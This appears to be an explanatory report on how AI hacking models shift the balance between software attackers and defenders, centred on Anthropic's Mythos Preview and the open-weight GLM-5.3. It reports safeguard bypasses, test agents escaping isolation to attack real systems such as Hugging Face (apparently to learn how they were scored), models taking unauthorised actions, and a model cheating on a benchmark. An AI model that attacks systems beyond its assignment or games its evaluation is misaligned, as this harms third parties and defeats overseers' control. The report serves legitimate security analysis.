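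Christiano applies the idea to a world in which people with aligned AI control 99 per cent of resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned AI, and copy whatever it does. They should then expect to end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. They might do better still by cooperating to shut the unaligned AI down, but his argument does not depend on such enforcement.

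The argument requires aligned AI to be as good at acquiring influence as its rival, and even a small handicap can matter over time. If the unaligned AI's resources double every year while safety limits hold the aligned side's growth to 80 per cent a year, the aligned side's initial lead of 99 to 1 would last about 44 years. If the limits held its growth to 50 per cent, the lead would last about 16 years.

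Christiano lists several ways the assumption could fail, starting with a failure to solve alignment. People may also neglect the distant future, or hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. In these last two cases, unaligned systems gain influence without outwitting anyone.

Wei Dai, a frequent writer on AI alignment, raised a deeper objection in the comments. A controllable AI respects its user's wishes, even when the user is mistaken. If an unaligned AI follows a plan too subtle for people to understand, they can't approve an equivalent plan, so their AI can't copy it. Christiano answered that people can give broad instructions, such as to gain influence that they can later use as they choose. Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was describing narrow instructions when he argued that the AI was safe and broad ones when he argued that it could compete.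 Christiano said he meant what users would want after careful thought. They did not settle how an AI should find that out, and anyone designing a defensive AI still has to choose how far it may go beyond what its user understands.

The assumption has a more basic limit when applied to protection against attackers, because it concerns the pursuit of influence and a terrorist may want only to destroy. Copying an attack is useful to a defender when the work reveals the remedy. A software company, for example, can search its own code for the flaws a hacker would look for and repair them first. Copying an attack helps a health ministry much less, because knowing which pathogen a terrorist might build does not provide a vaccine.

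## Claude Mythos Preview: building a dangerous model to defend against it

Anthropic built Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software. Instead of selling it to everyone, in April 2026 Anthropic began giving selected defenders access so that companies could search their own software for flaws on a very large scale. This gave the defenders a head start, but they found flaws much faster than anyone repaired them. Tests of similar models also led to several real break-ins.

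### Who had access and how strong the model was

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, along with Project Glasswing, the programme for sharing it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, eleven other organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says these included organisations in power, water and health care, sectors the first group had barely covered.

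Sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking ability, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on several hacking tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen such tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. It scored in April what the trend predicted for November. GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Some people missed the difference because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and others because both models were near the top score on the older tests.

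Britain's AISI also found a jump in capability. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks from start to finish, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May. One was the 32-step attack in which the open-weight GLM-5.2 later stalled about a third of the way through. Mythos Preview completed the other, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. Every other model had failed all ten, according to Epoch AI. Nobody was defending either network, so the results are weak evidence of how the model would fare against a well-run bank.

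### Thousands of flaws and far fewer repairs

By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which let anyone use their code and often rely on volunteers to maintain it. The model found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. By 22 May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and judged 1,587 real and 1,094 serious. Anthropic had notified maintainers of 530 flaws it considered serious, including some that reviewers had not checked, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them.

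Anthropic gave three reasons why few flaws had been fixed. Maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many were overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

Later counts make the first reason look less important. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records Anthropic's totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports the October figure for the number of flaws, which combines a survey of partners with Anthropic's own scans. The security company VulnCheck published its own count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

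| What the count covers | Flaws | Repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source flaws disclosed to maintainers by 22 May | 1,596 | 97 |
| Open-source flaws disclosed to maintainers by 2 November | 5,087 | 629 |
| Partner survey and Anthropic's scans, 6 October | about 134,500 | over 9,300 |
| VulnCheck's count of Anthropic's findings, 9 November | 37,966 | 217 |

Between May and November, Anthropic disclosed about 21 open-source flaws a day and maintainers repaired about three. The share repaired rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number left unrepaired tripled to about 4,450. Even if all 629 repairs had gone to flaws disclosed by May, about 60 per cent of those flaws would still have been open more than five months later. Anthropic counts only the repairs it knows about, so the true number of repairs may be higher.

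The other counts are harder to interpret. The survey covered only 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, and Anthropic thinks the full number of flaws is at least five times higher. VulnCheck lists more findings as public than Anthropic lists as disclosed, so the two evidently count different things. VulnCheck also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. VulnCheck knew of only two flaws credited to Anthropic that attackers had used. That could mean most of the flaws mattered little, or that defenders reached the important ones first.

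Companies that own their code can repair flaws much faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to read a stranger's report. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers repaired over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. Under the timing rule, Glasswing greatly shortened the part of A spent finding flaws, but did much less to shorten the part spent repairing them and getting users to install the new version.

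### Whether the access limits held

The limits on access failed on the first day. A few people in a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on 7 April and used it regularly afterwards, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they got in partly because one of them was a contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating access through a supplier and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had the model before CISA, the American government's civilian cyberdefence agency.

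Anthropic still held the weights and could cut the group off. But every partner has staff and suppliers who might share a login, and the number of partners soon quadrupled. Even perfect limits on access would have kept this level of skill from attackers for only about six months, because by October the best open-weight model scored nearly as well as Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index.

### The American export directive

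On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 was for public use and had strict safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, wherever they lived, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

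Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the administration said Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously.

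Anthropic replied that the technique had not unlocked any special capabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws in the company's tests, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 80 security executives and experts also asked the government to lift the order.

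The order's legal basis was doubtful too. Customers receive no copy of the models, so it was unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything, as with rented chips. According to Harvard Law Review, the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company in confidence that it needs a licence. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of Congress asked for the factual basis of the supposed military risk. In July, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that there had been no review across government departments and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

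On 26 June the government let about 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it lifted all the controls. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, which gathers intelligence and helps protect US networks, was among the users who had lost access. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also stopped more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

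For two and a half weeks, the order kept a strong model from some of the country's own defenders and from the public. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker who wanted to repeat what Amazon had done could have used Kimi K2.7, which no American licence could withdraw. The order might have made more sense for Mythos 5, since no weaker model could match its full hacking skill, but only vetted partners had access to it.

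### The argument for building the model

Glasswing depends on an argument that makes outmatching look inseparable from the danger it is meant to prevent:

1. Defenders must find software flaws before attackers do.
2. Finding flaws takes the same skill as exploiting them.
3. Defenders must therefore build the kind of AI they want to deny to attackers.

Defenders need to hurry only if attackers will soon be able to find the same flaws. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and the progress of open-weight models since then suggests this estimate was about right. But some defences work without anyone finding the flaw. Multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity, limits what a thief can do with a stolen password, and rewriting old programs in "memory-safe" languages removes a class of mistakes. Anthropic recommends multi-factor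 login and stronger default settings partly because they help even when the repair for a particular flaw is late.

These measures cannot entirely replace the search for flaws. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library that runs on billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge certificates and run a fake bank website that looked genuine. Even a careful customer with a good password could have been fooled, so someone had to find and repair the flaw.

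The second premise combines two skills that Epoch AI separates. Discovery means finding a flaw, such as a program copying text into memory without checking its length. Exploit development, in this example, means working out exactly which text would let an intruder take control. An attacker needs both skills, but a defender can add the missing check without developing an exploit.

Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploit development. The evidence that it was better at finding flaws is indirect, because there was no good test of discovery with room left to show improvement. Twenty-one large organisations reported 262 per cent more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average, but Anthropic had also just paid for an enormous amount of searching, and weaker models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even small open models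 can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it among millions of lines of code, so AISLE's claim only moderately supports relying on small models.

The curl project gives a better comparison, because its maintainers had already used several AI tools on the code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had. This suggests that earlier models had already found most of what there was to find, but one unusually well-checked program isn't enough to be sure.

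### Whether a weaker or narrower model is enough

Skill at exploitation still helps defenders because it lets a model prove that a flaw is real. Suppose 90 per cent of one model's reports are correct and only 30 per cent of another's. To confirm 900 real flaws, reviewers would have to read 1,000 reports from the first model or 3,000 from the second. At two hours per report, the second model's reports would take 4,000 more hours of skilled work. Reviewers and maintainers are already the bottleneck, so saving their time could matter more than finding a few additional flaws.

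A defender often needs less proof than an attacker does. A crash can be enough to show that a program mishandles memory, while an attacker usually wants to run commands. In one set of 1,507 known flaws, Claude Opus 4.6, which was already generally available, caused the intended crash about 74 per cent of the time. A defender could use such a model for most of the work and send only the doubtful cases to a stronger one. Judging how serious a flaw is takes more skill. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks found Mythos Preview useful for spotting minor flaws that an attacker could combine into a serious break-in.

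A developer may not be able to build a model that finds and repairs software flaws but can't exploit them. Fable 5 comes closest among Anthropic's models, but only because separate filters restrict its answers. When it launched, those filters also stopped many requests to find flaws, because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same thing. Anyone who stole the weights would get the full model without the filters. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's hacking ability comes directly from its general ability to understand and change complex software. To avoid creating that hacking ability, a company might have to stop improving its programming models, which are among its most valuable products.

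This also weakens the word "must" in the argument's conclusion. Anthropic built a better general model, found that it was dangerous, and then had to decide whom to give it to. It did not need to build a dangerous model for defence. Once such a model exists, lending it to defenders first is much easier to justify than selling it to everyone or leaving it unused. The evidence gives less reason to build one purely for defence, at least while maintainers are working through flaws that existing models have found.

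### What testing the models cost

Developers have to test a model's hacking ability to know how dangerous it is, and they often switch off its safeguards to do so. During such a test at OpenAI, agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and OpenAI worked out a week later that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in training models for release, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

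Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered three organisations' real systems during tests. Anadolu Agency reported that malicious software from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that an outside tester's environment had accidentally been left connected to the internet. It blames poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a separate AISI test that deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, the model again took unauthorised actions.

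*Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth break-in that Anthropic had found. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder incidents, some involving American government websites. In one type, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company said the effects were minimal, and it had briefed the White House.

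Better isolation would have prevented some of these incidents, so they are not an inevitable result of having a strong model. But the danger grows as models improve, because a more capable model can better exploit mistakes in the test environment. In an AISI simulation without OpenAI's hacking filters, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

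OpenAI had announced on 1 September that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the top level on its scale of dangerous hacking ability. It had first treated a model as "High", the level below, only seven months earlier. It began releasing Astra two days after the announcement and made much the same choice as Anthropic. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers was to get the model's full ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

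### Whether building it speeds up rivals

Another objection is that each defensive advance gives rivals something to copy. They learn from an announcement that a level of skill is possible, and they can distil some of it from a public version. Anthropic replies that others would build such models anyway, perhaps without safeguards. If so, a company that holds back protects nobody and loses the chance to warn defenders.

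Epoch AI's seven-month estimate helps show what the dispute depends on. Suppose that without Mythos Preview, closed models would have reached its level in November 2026, and that open-weight models usually trail them by six months.

| What happens | Closed models reach the level | Open-weight models reach it | Defenders' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody makes an early jump | November 2026 | May 2027 | 6 months |
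| One company jumps and others keep to the old schedule | April 2026 | May 2027 | 13 months |
| One company jumps and others speed up as much | April 2026 | October 2026 | 6 months |

Building early gives defenders seven more months only if rivals don't speed up. If they do, defenders get the same lead as before, and attackers get the capability seven months sooner. The near-match by an open-weight model in October looks more like the last row of the table than the second. That doesn't prove anyone copied Anthropic, because progress may have been speeding up everywhere. GPT-5.5, which also appeared in April, roughly equalled the early version of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI could hardly have copied it in a few weeks.

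The developers' reply is therefore at least partly right, but every leading company can use it to excuse its next model. Mythos Preview completed 29.2 per cent of the runs in CyScenarioBench, a test of long attacks, and Anthropic's later models soon passed it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 76.3 per cent for that model, at about a third of Mythos Preview's price. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public, scored 67.6 per cent with its safeguards off. If these scores are comparable, anyone who stole Opus 5.5's weights that autumn would have had a stronger hacking tool than the model Anthropic had considered too dangerous to sell in April.

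## Attack and defence once strong open-weight models were out

Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3 by the end of August 2026, so attackers no longer had to steal a model to get hacking skill close to Mythos Preview's. That autumn is the best test so far of how defenders cope when attackers can no longer be denied such a model. Many security companies counted 30 to 100 per cent more breaches in October than in earlier periods, and some had to turn victims away. But defenders using closed models found the most alarming flaws of that month, and the main accounts of the attacks do not name GLM-5.3 as the attackers' tool.

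In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had already warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could keep the AI abilities behind such attacks from malicious users.

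### What anyone could download

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). After the weights were published, Anthropic's researchers altered them so that the model refused less but could still do most of its normal work, Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

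Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on a set of flaws in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built a working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On a harder internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 per cent of tasks, where GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had never succeeded.

GLM-5.3 looks weaker on long attacks. The security company Irregular ran it on 13 multi-stage scenarios from CyScenarioBench, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. If Irregular ran each scenario equally often, GLM-5.3 succeeded in at most 23 per cent of runs, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough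 because the two models may not have faced identical scenarios.

Some of its scores also overstate its skill. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs the researchers examined. Remembering the original code makes a planted change easier to spot, but helps much less with finding a flaw that was already in the original.

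### The flaws of October

Security staff call October 2026 "Black October" because of a rush of serious flaws and break-ins. Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 flaws in that month's update, more than in all of 2025, largely because software makers and researchers were using AI to look for them. The number of flaws is a poor measure of harm, since most never feature in a known attack. The report names one flaw in the update that attackers were already using.

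The best-known case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites. An attacker could use them to read passwords from a server's memory or take the server over. Researchers at the security company Calif found the flaws first and built working attacks in early August, partly with AI tools supplied through an OpenAI programme, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. OpenAI and the Google-owned company Wiz later found the same flaws independently. Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both closed models, according to Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* (2026).

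PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem for two years but did not see it as urgent (Tom's Hardware, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, 2026). Experts had judged some of the bugs too complicated to exploit. A Wiz researcher told WIRED that no attacker could have used them, "at least, not a human one". Software makers have left many other known bugs unfixed for similar reasons, and AI may have made some of those dangerous too.

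Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the public announcement of the flaws, and does not know how the attacker learned of them. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after the announcement and millions within a day. Most seem to have failed. On 26 October the company Dream Research reported that somebody had used PHP2Shell to take over 24 firewalls in four countries, including two at an organisation affiliated with the US government. The company found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attacker's machines but no direct evidence that AI wrote the attack.

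Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* follows up on the main cases from one week of the month and on an earlier GitLab flaw.

| Flaw | Fixed or blocked | Use in attacks by early November |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | 21 October | 24 firewalls taken over, many failed attempts |
| Brotli, a program for compressing data | 21 October | Officially listed as exploited, few details |
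| Plex, a home media server | early August | Confirmed, attackers installed cryptocurrency miners |
| GitLab, a site for storing code | 21 October | None reported |
| GitLab, an earlier flaw | 12 October | Attempts detected |
| eMudhra, weak keys for website certificates | 17 October | None confirmed |

The table shows confirmed break-ins through only two of the six, though the true number may be higher. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, as saying that confirmed break-ins usually come to light weeks or months later.

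The lag between closed and open-weight models probably still helped defenders with PHP2Shell. An attacker has to adapt the attack to each server's version and settings. In Hacktron's tests, closed models did this within hours, but the open models never managed it.

### The harm confirmed by December

*Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (The Business Times, 2026) reports a Reuters survey of 16 companies that respond to hacks, insure against them or sell related technology. Sygnia, an Israeli company, had three times as many cases as in October 2025. Kroll had 72 per cent more, LevelBlue 60 per cent and Booz Allen Hamilton 27 per cent. Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as it had between January and June.

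Other companies saw much less change. Sophos and Huntress counted about as many incidents as a year earlier, although Sophos billed 23 per cent more hours, according to Infobae's *Empresas de ciberseguridad rechazan clientes hackeados* (2026). Rapid7's total rose by 41 per cent, but its serious incidents stayed flat and the growth came from low-level attacks. The survey is good evidence of a real increase, but it is a poor guide to the size of that increase because the companies count incidents differently and compare October with different periods. News of Black October may also have raised the counts by prompting more customers to call.

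Several break-ins caused definite harm:

- Thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Firms Turn Down Work As Breeches Jump 100%* (2026) calls it a record but does not say how they got in.
- The FBI warned about ARTEX, an AI-powered hacking tool whose users gained high-level access to companies' systems in under three hours. It also identified attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which thieves stole the data of about 67,000 customers.
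- Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments for police and banks, said an intruder using "offensive agentic techniques" had reached customers' names and email addresses. It found no sign that the intruder saw its investigations, according to Root.cz's *Postřehy z bezpečnosti*.
- Attackers tampered with refrigeration in French supermarkets overnight, turning the units into ovens, and similar attacks hit other European shops three weeks later. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) does not mention AI in connection with these.
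- A break-in at a contractor for California's education department exposed personal information about millions of students, according to Business Today's *From compromised certificates to malicious software*, which likewise gives no role to AI.

AI's role is clear only in the ARTEX and Chainalysis cases, and neither account identifies the model. Attackers had used ARTEX since at least August, so it may have first run on a model older than GLM-5.3. Experts told Reuters that freely available tools for running AI agents had made hackers much more effective. That is plausible, but nobody yet knows how much of October's increase came from open-weight models.

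Defensive measures also caused some disruption. Britain took 32 government services offline after the PHP announcement, mostly as a precaution while staff installed the fix.

### Fixes that show attackers where to look

Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it ships them to users. It labels them as ordinary improvements, as KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) explains, but someone who recognises a fix learns where the flaw is. The patch gap is the time between a fix's publication and the update's arrival, when users still have the flaw.

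In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) describe how their team at Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could use public security fixes to attack software that had not yet received them. They gave the model a Firefox release, some simple tools and only the information public on the day of that release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped, then left it to work alone for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to build a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

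The model succeeded against all six releases that were current between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers described the work as a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them.

The six results are not fully independent. Attacks on the most recent releases also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla closed it on 27 October after hearing from Epoch AI, which should make later attacks of this kind harder. The team spent about $100,000 on similar attempts on Chrome without success, although a stronger model or better instructions might have done better. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

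The study shows that a published fix can help attackers before it helps users, because attackers can study it from the day it appears, but it protects users only once they install it. Plex had fixed its flaws more than two months before a researcher described them publicly on 16 October. Attacks began about a day later, on home servers whose owners had never updated.

Even careful people can get an update wrong. The volunteers behind Alpine Linux, an operating system, installed GitLab 19.3.4 by mistake when they needed 19.3.5. Attackers targeted their server on 20 and 21 October. The volunteers then installed a newer version, but the flaw remained because GitLab had put the fix in a component that Alpine's copy did not use. They found no evidence that the attackers got in, but rebuilt the server and changed every password.

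Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship them. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours can still attack between updates. Keeping the source code secret offers limited protection. The source code for the core of Windows is not public, but Mythos Preview built eight complete attacks after Anthropic gave it 21 fixes for that code.

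### Why more searching can help either side

Easier searching helps attackers find flaws and defenders remove them, so it is not obvious who gains. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued that when both sides invest more, the attacker often gains at first and the defender gains later, once the defender's effort covers nearly every way in.

A simple calculation shows why this might happen with software. Suppose a program has N flaws, and each side has an independent chance p of finding any one of them. The attacker can use the flaws that it finds and the defender misses:

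usable flaws = N × p × (1 − p)

If there are 100 flaws and each side has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one, the attacker can use about nine that the defender has missed. That number peaks at 25 when the chance is 50 per cent, then falls to nine at 90 per cent and about one at 99 per cent. Better tools on both sides help the attacker until each side can find half the flaws, and further improvement helps the defender.

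However, an attacker may need only one flaw. When both sides find 99 per cent of the flaws, the chance that the attacker has at least one that the defender missed is still 63 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, it falls to about 10 per cent. Defenders therefore have to find almost every flaw before they can count on being safe.

In Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, the Firefox team argues that it is approaching that point. Attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expert work on finding one flaw, while defenders had to cover everything. If machines can find whatever people can, those months of work no longer give attackers much of an advantage. The team says it has found no kind of flaw that people can find but Mythos Preview cannot.

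In November OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026), even though Mozilla had already fixed hundreds with earlier models. Stronger models may keep finding flaws that older ones missed, and programmers add new ones whenever they write code. PHP is much further behind in finding and fixing its flaws. It has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, so better searching may still help its attackers more than its defenders.

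The formula assumes that searches are independent, which is pessimistic. Two people who run the same model on the same code will find many of the same flaws, so an attacker who searches after the defender may find few left. This is a good reason to give defenders the strongest model first, provided they repair the flaws they find.

### Two patching speeds

The formula also assumes defenders repair a flaw the moment they find it. Suppose instead that a program has 100 flaws, and defenders find ten a week and immediately publish a fix for each. Attackers can use a flaw as soon as its fix is public, and every user installs the fix one week later in one case and 12 weeks later in another. For comparison, suppose defenders never search and attackers find one flaw a week by themselves. The table shows how many flaws attackers can use.

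| | Week 5 | Week 12 | Week 26 | Week 52 | Total over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders search, users install in 1 week | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 flaw-weeks |
| Defenders search, users install in 12 weeks | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1,200 flaw-weeks |
| Only attackers search | 5 | 12 | 26 | 52 | 1,378 flaw-weeks |

A flaw-week is one usable flaw for one week. The search cuts the year's exposure by more than nine-tenths with fast installation, but by only an eighth with slow installation. In the slow case, users face 100 usable flaws in the third month instead of 12. They are better off from about the fifth month, if their business survives until then. The example leaves out the few flaws that attackers would find before defenders did, and it treats all flaws as equally dangerous.

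October may have been the bad early stretch of the slow case. Defenders were publishing fixes at a record rate, and many users could not keep up. In the first week after the PHP fix, the number of vulnerable machines on the internet fell by about 67 per cent, according to Wiz's figures in Hacktron's follow-up. But nearly half of the affected organisations still had the flaw at the end of that week, presumably because missing one machine was enough to leave an organisation vulnerable. The remaining machines may take much longer to fix, because about 73 per cent of PHP installations were running versions that no longer get support.

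Users who never update remain exposed permanently, and attackers learn a little more about how to exploit their systems from every fix published for others. Central protection can cover some of these users. For example, Cloudflare began blocking PHP2Shell attacks about nine hours before the announcement, even for customers on its free plan.

The programmer jyn had predicted in September that installing fixes would be the hard part. jyn's *a year to fix security* argues that AI can now find and repair flaws fast enough, but that cheap open models have left little time to get the fixes to users.

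### What each side pays

Mozilla's old aim was to make attacks on Firefox so expensive that only people with almost unlimited budgets could afford them. This no longer works when an attack costs $1,000 per release. A thief who made $10 from each victim would recover the money after 100 victims, or one in every two million Firefox users. In one of Anthropic's tests, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 built an attack on Chrome from known flaws, using 20 minutes of a person's time and $20.40 of computing.

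The first attack costs more than these figures. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 on the Firefox project, including experiments and a realistic test environment, which is about $17,000 for each of the six releases. The total supports Lambert's earlier argument in Interconnects that people need computing power and tools, as well as the weights, to match the results of a model's developer. But a gang can reuse its tools, and it doesn't need its own chips as long as hosting companies sell access to the model and don't refuse such work.

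Defenders can also spread the cost of searching for flaws, because one repair serves every user of a program, but each user still bears the cost of installing it. If 100,000 companies each spend an hour of staff time worth $50 on an update, they spend $5 million in total, regardless of what the flaw cost to find. Cheaper AI reduces the cost of finding flaws for both sides, but it does much less to reduce the cost of installing updates, which is the defenders' largest expense.

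Attackers also have work that AI does not yet do for them. One of the companies that Sygnia turned away decided to pay its extortionists, who replied that they were too busy and would get in touch when they had capacity.

### Whether an open release in April would have been fine

In early October Lambert used GLM-5.3 as evidence against the early warnings about Mythos Preview. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, for example, had said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Lambert judged that GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level, and that little had changed in the month since its release. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He thought incidents would have risen, but that this would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

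By 30 October he still largely stood by the claim but had become nervous about it, and he stressed that he was not a cybersecurity expert. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for the expensive change in working habits that the software industry would have to make. He also pointed out that the Firefox attack harms nobody until the attacker gets people to visit the page.

The best reason to doubt him is that when GLM-5.3 came out in August, selected defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for nearly five months through Project Glasswing. Attackers with an open copy of Mythos Preview in April could have looked for the 271 Firefox flaws that Mozilla repaired with the model's help. If those repairs helped make autumn tolerable, the outcome doesn't show that defenders would have managed without them.

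He also had little evidence when he made the claim. Many break-ins take more than a month to be discovered, as O'Reilly's remark about PHP suggests, and the Reuters survey appeared almost two months later. GLM-5.3 may also be weaker than Mythos Preview on long attacks. If so, an open Mythos Preview would have done more harm in its first month than GLM-5.3 did.

Even a steady acceleration can cause a sudden failure when defenders have a fixed number of staff. Suppose a response team can handle ten cases a week and usually gets nine. If cases rise by 30 per cent, it gets almost 12 and has to turn away nearly two a week instead of none. Sygnia's experience on 29 October looks much like this.

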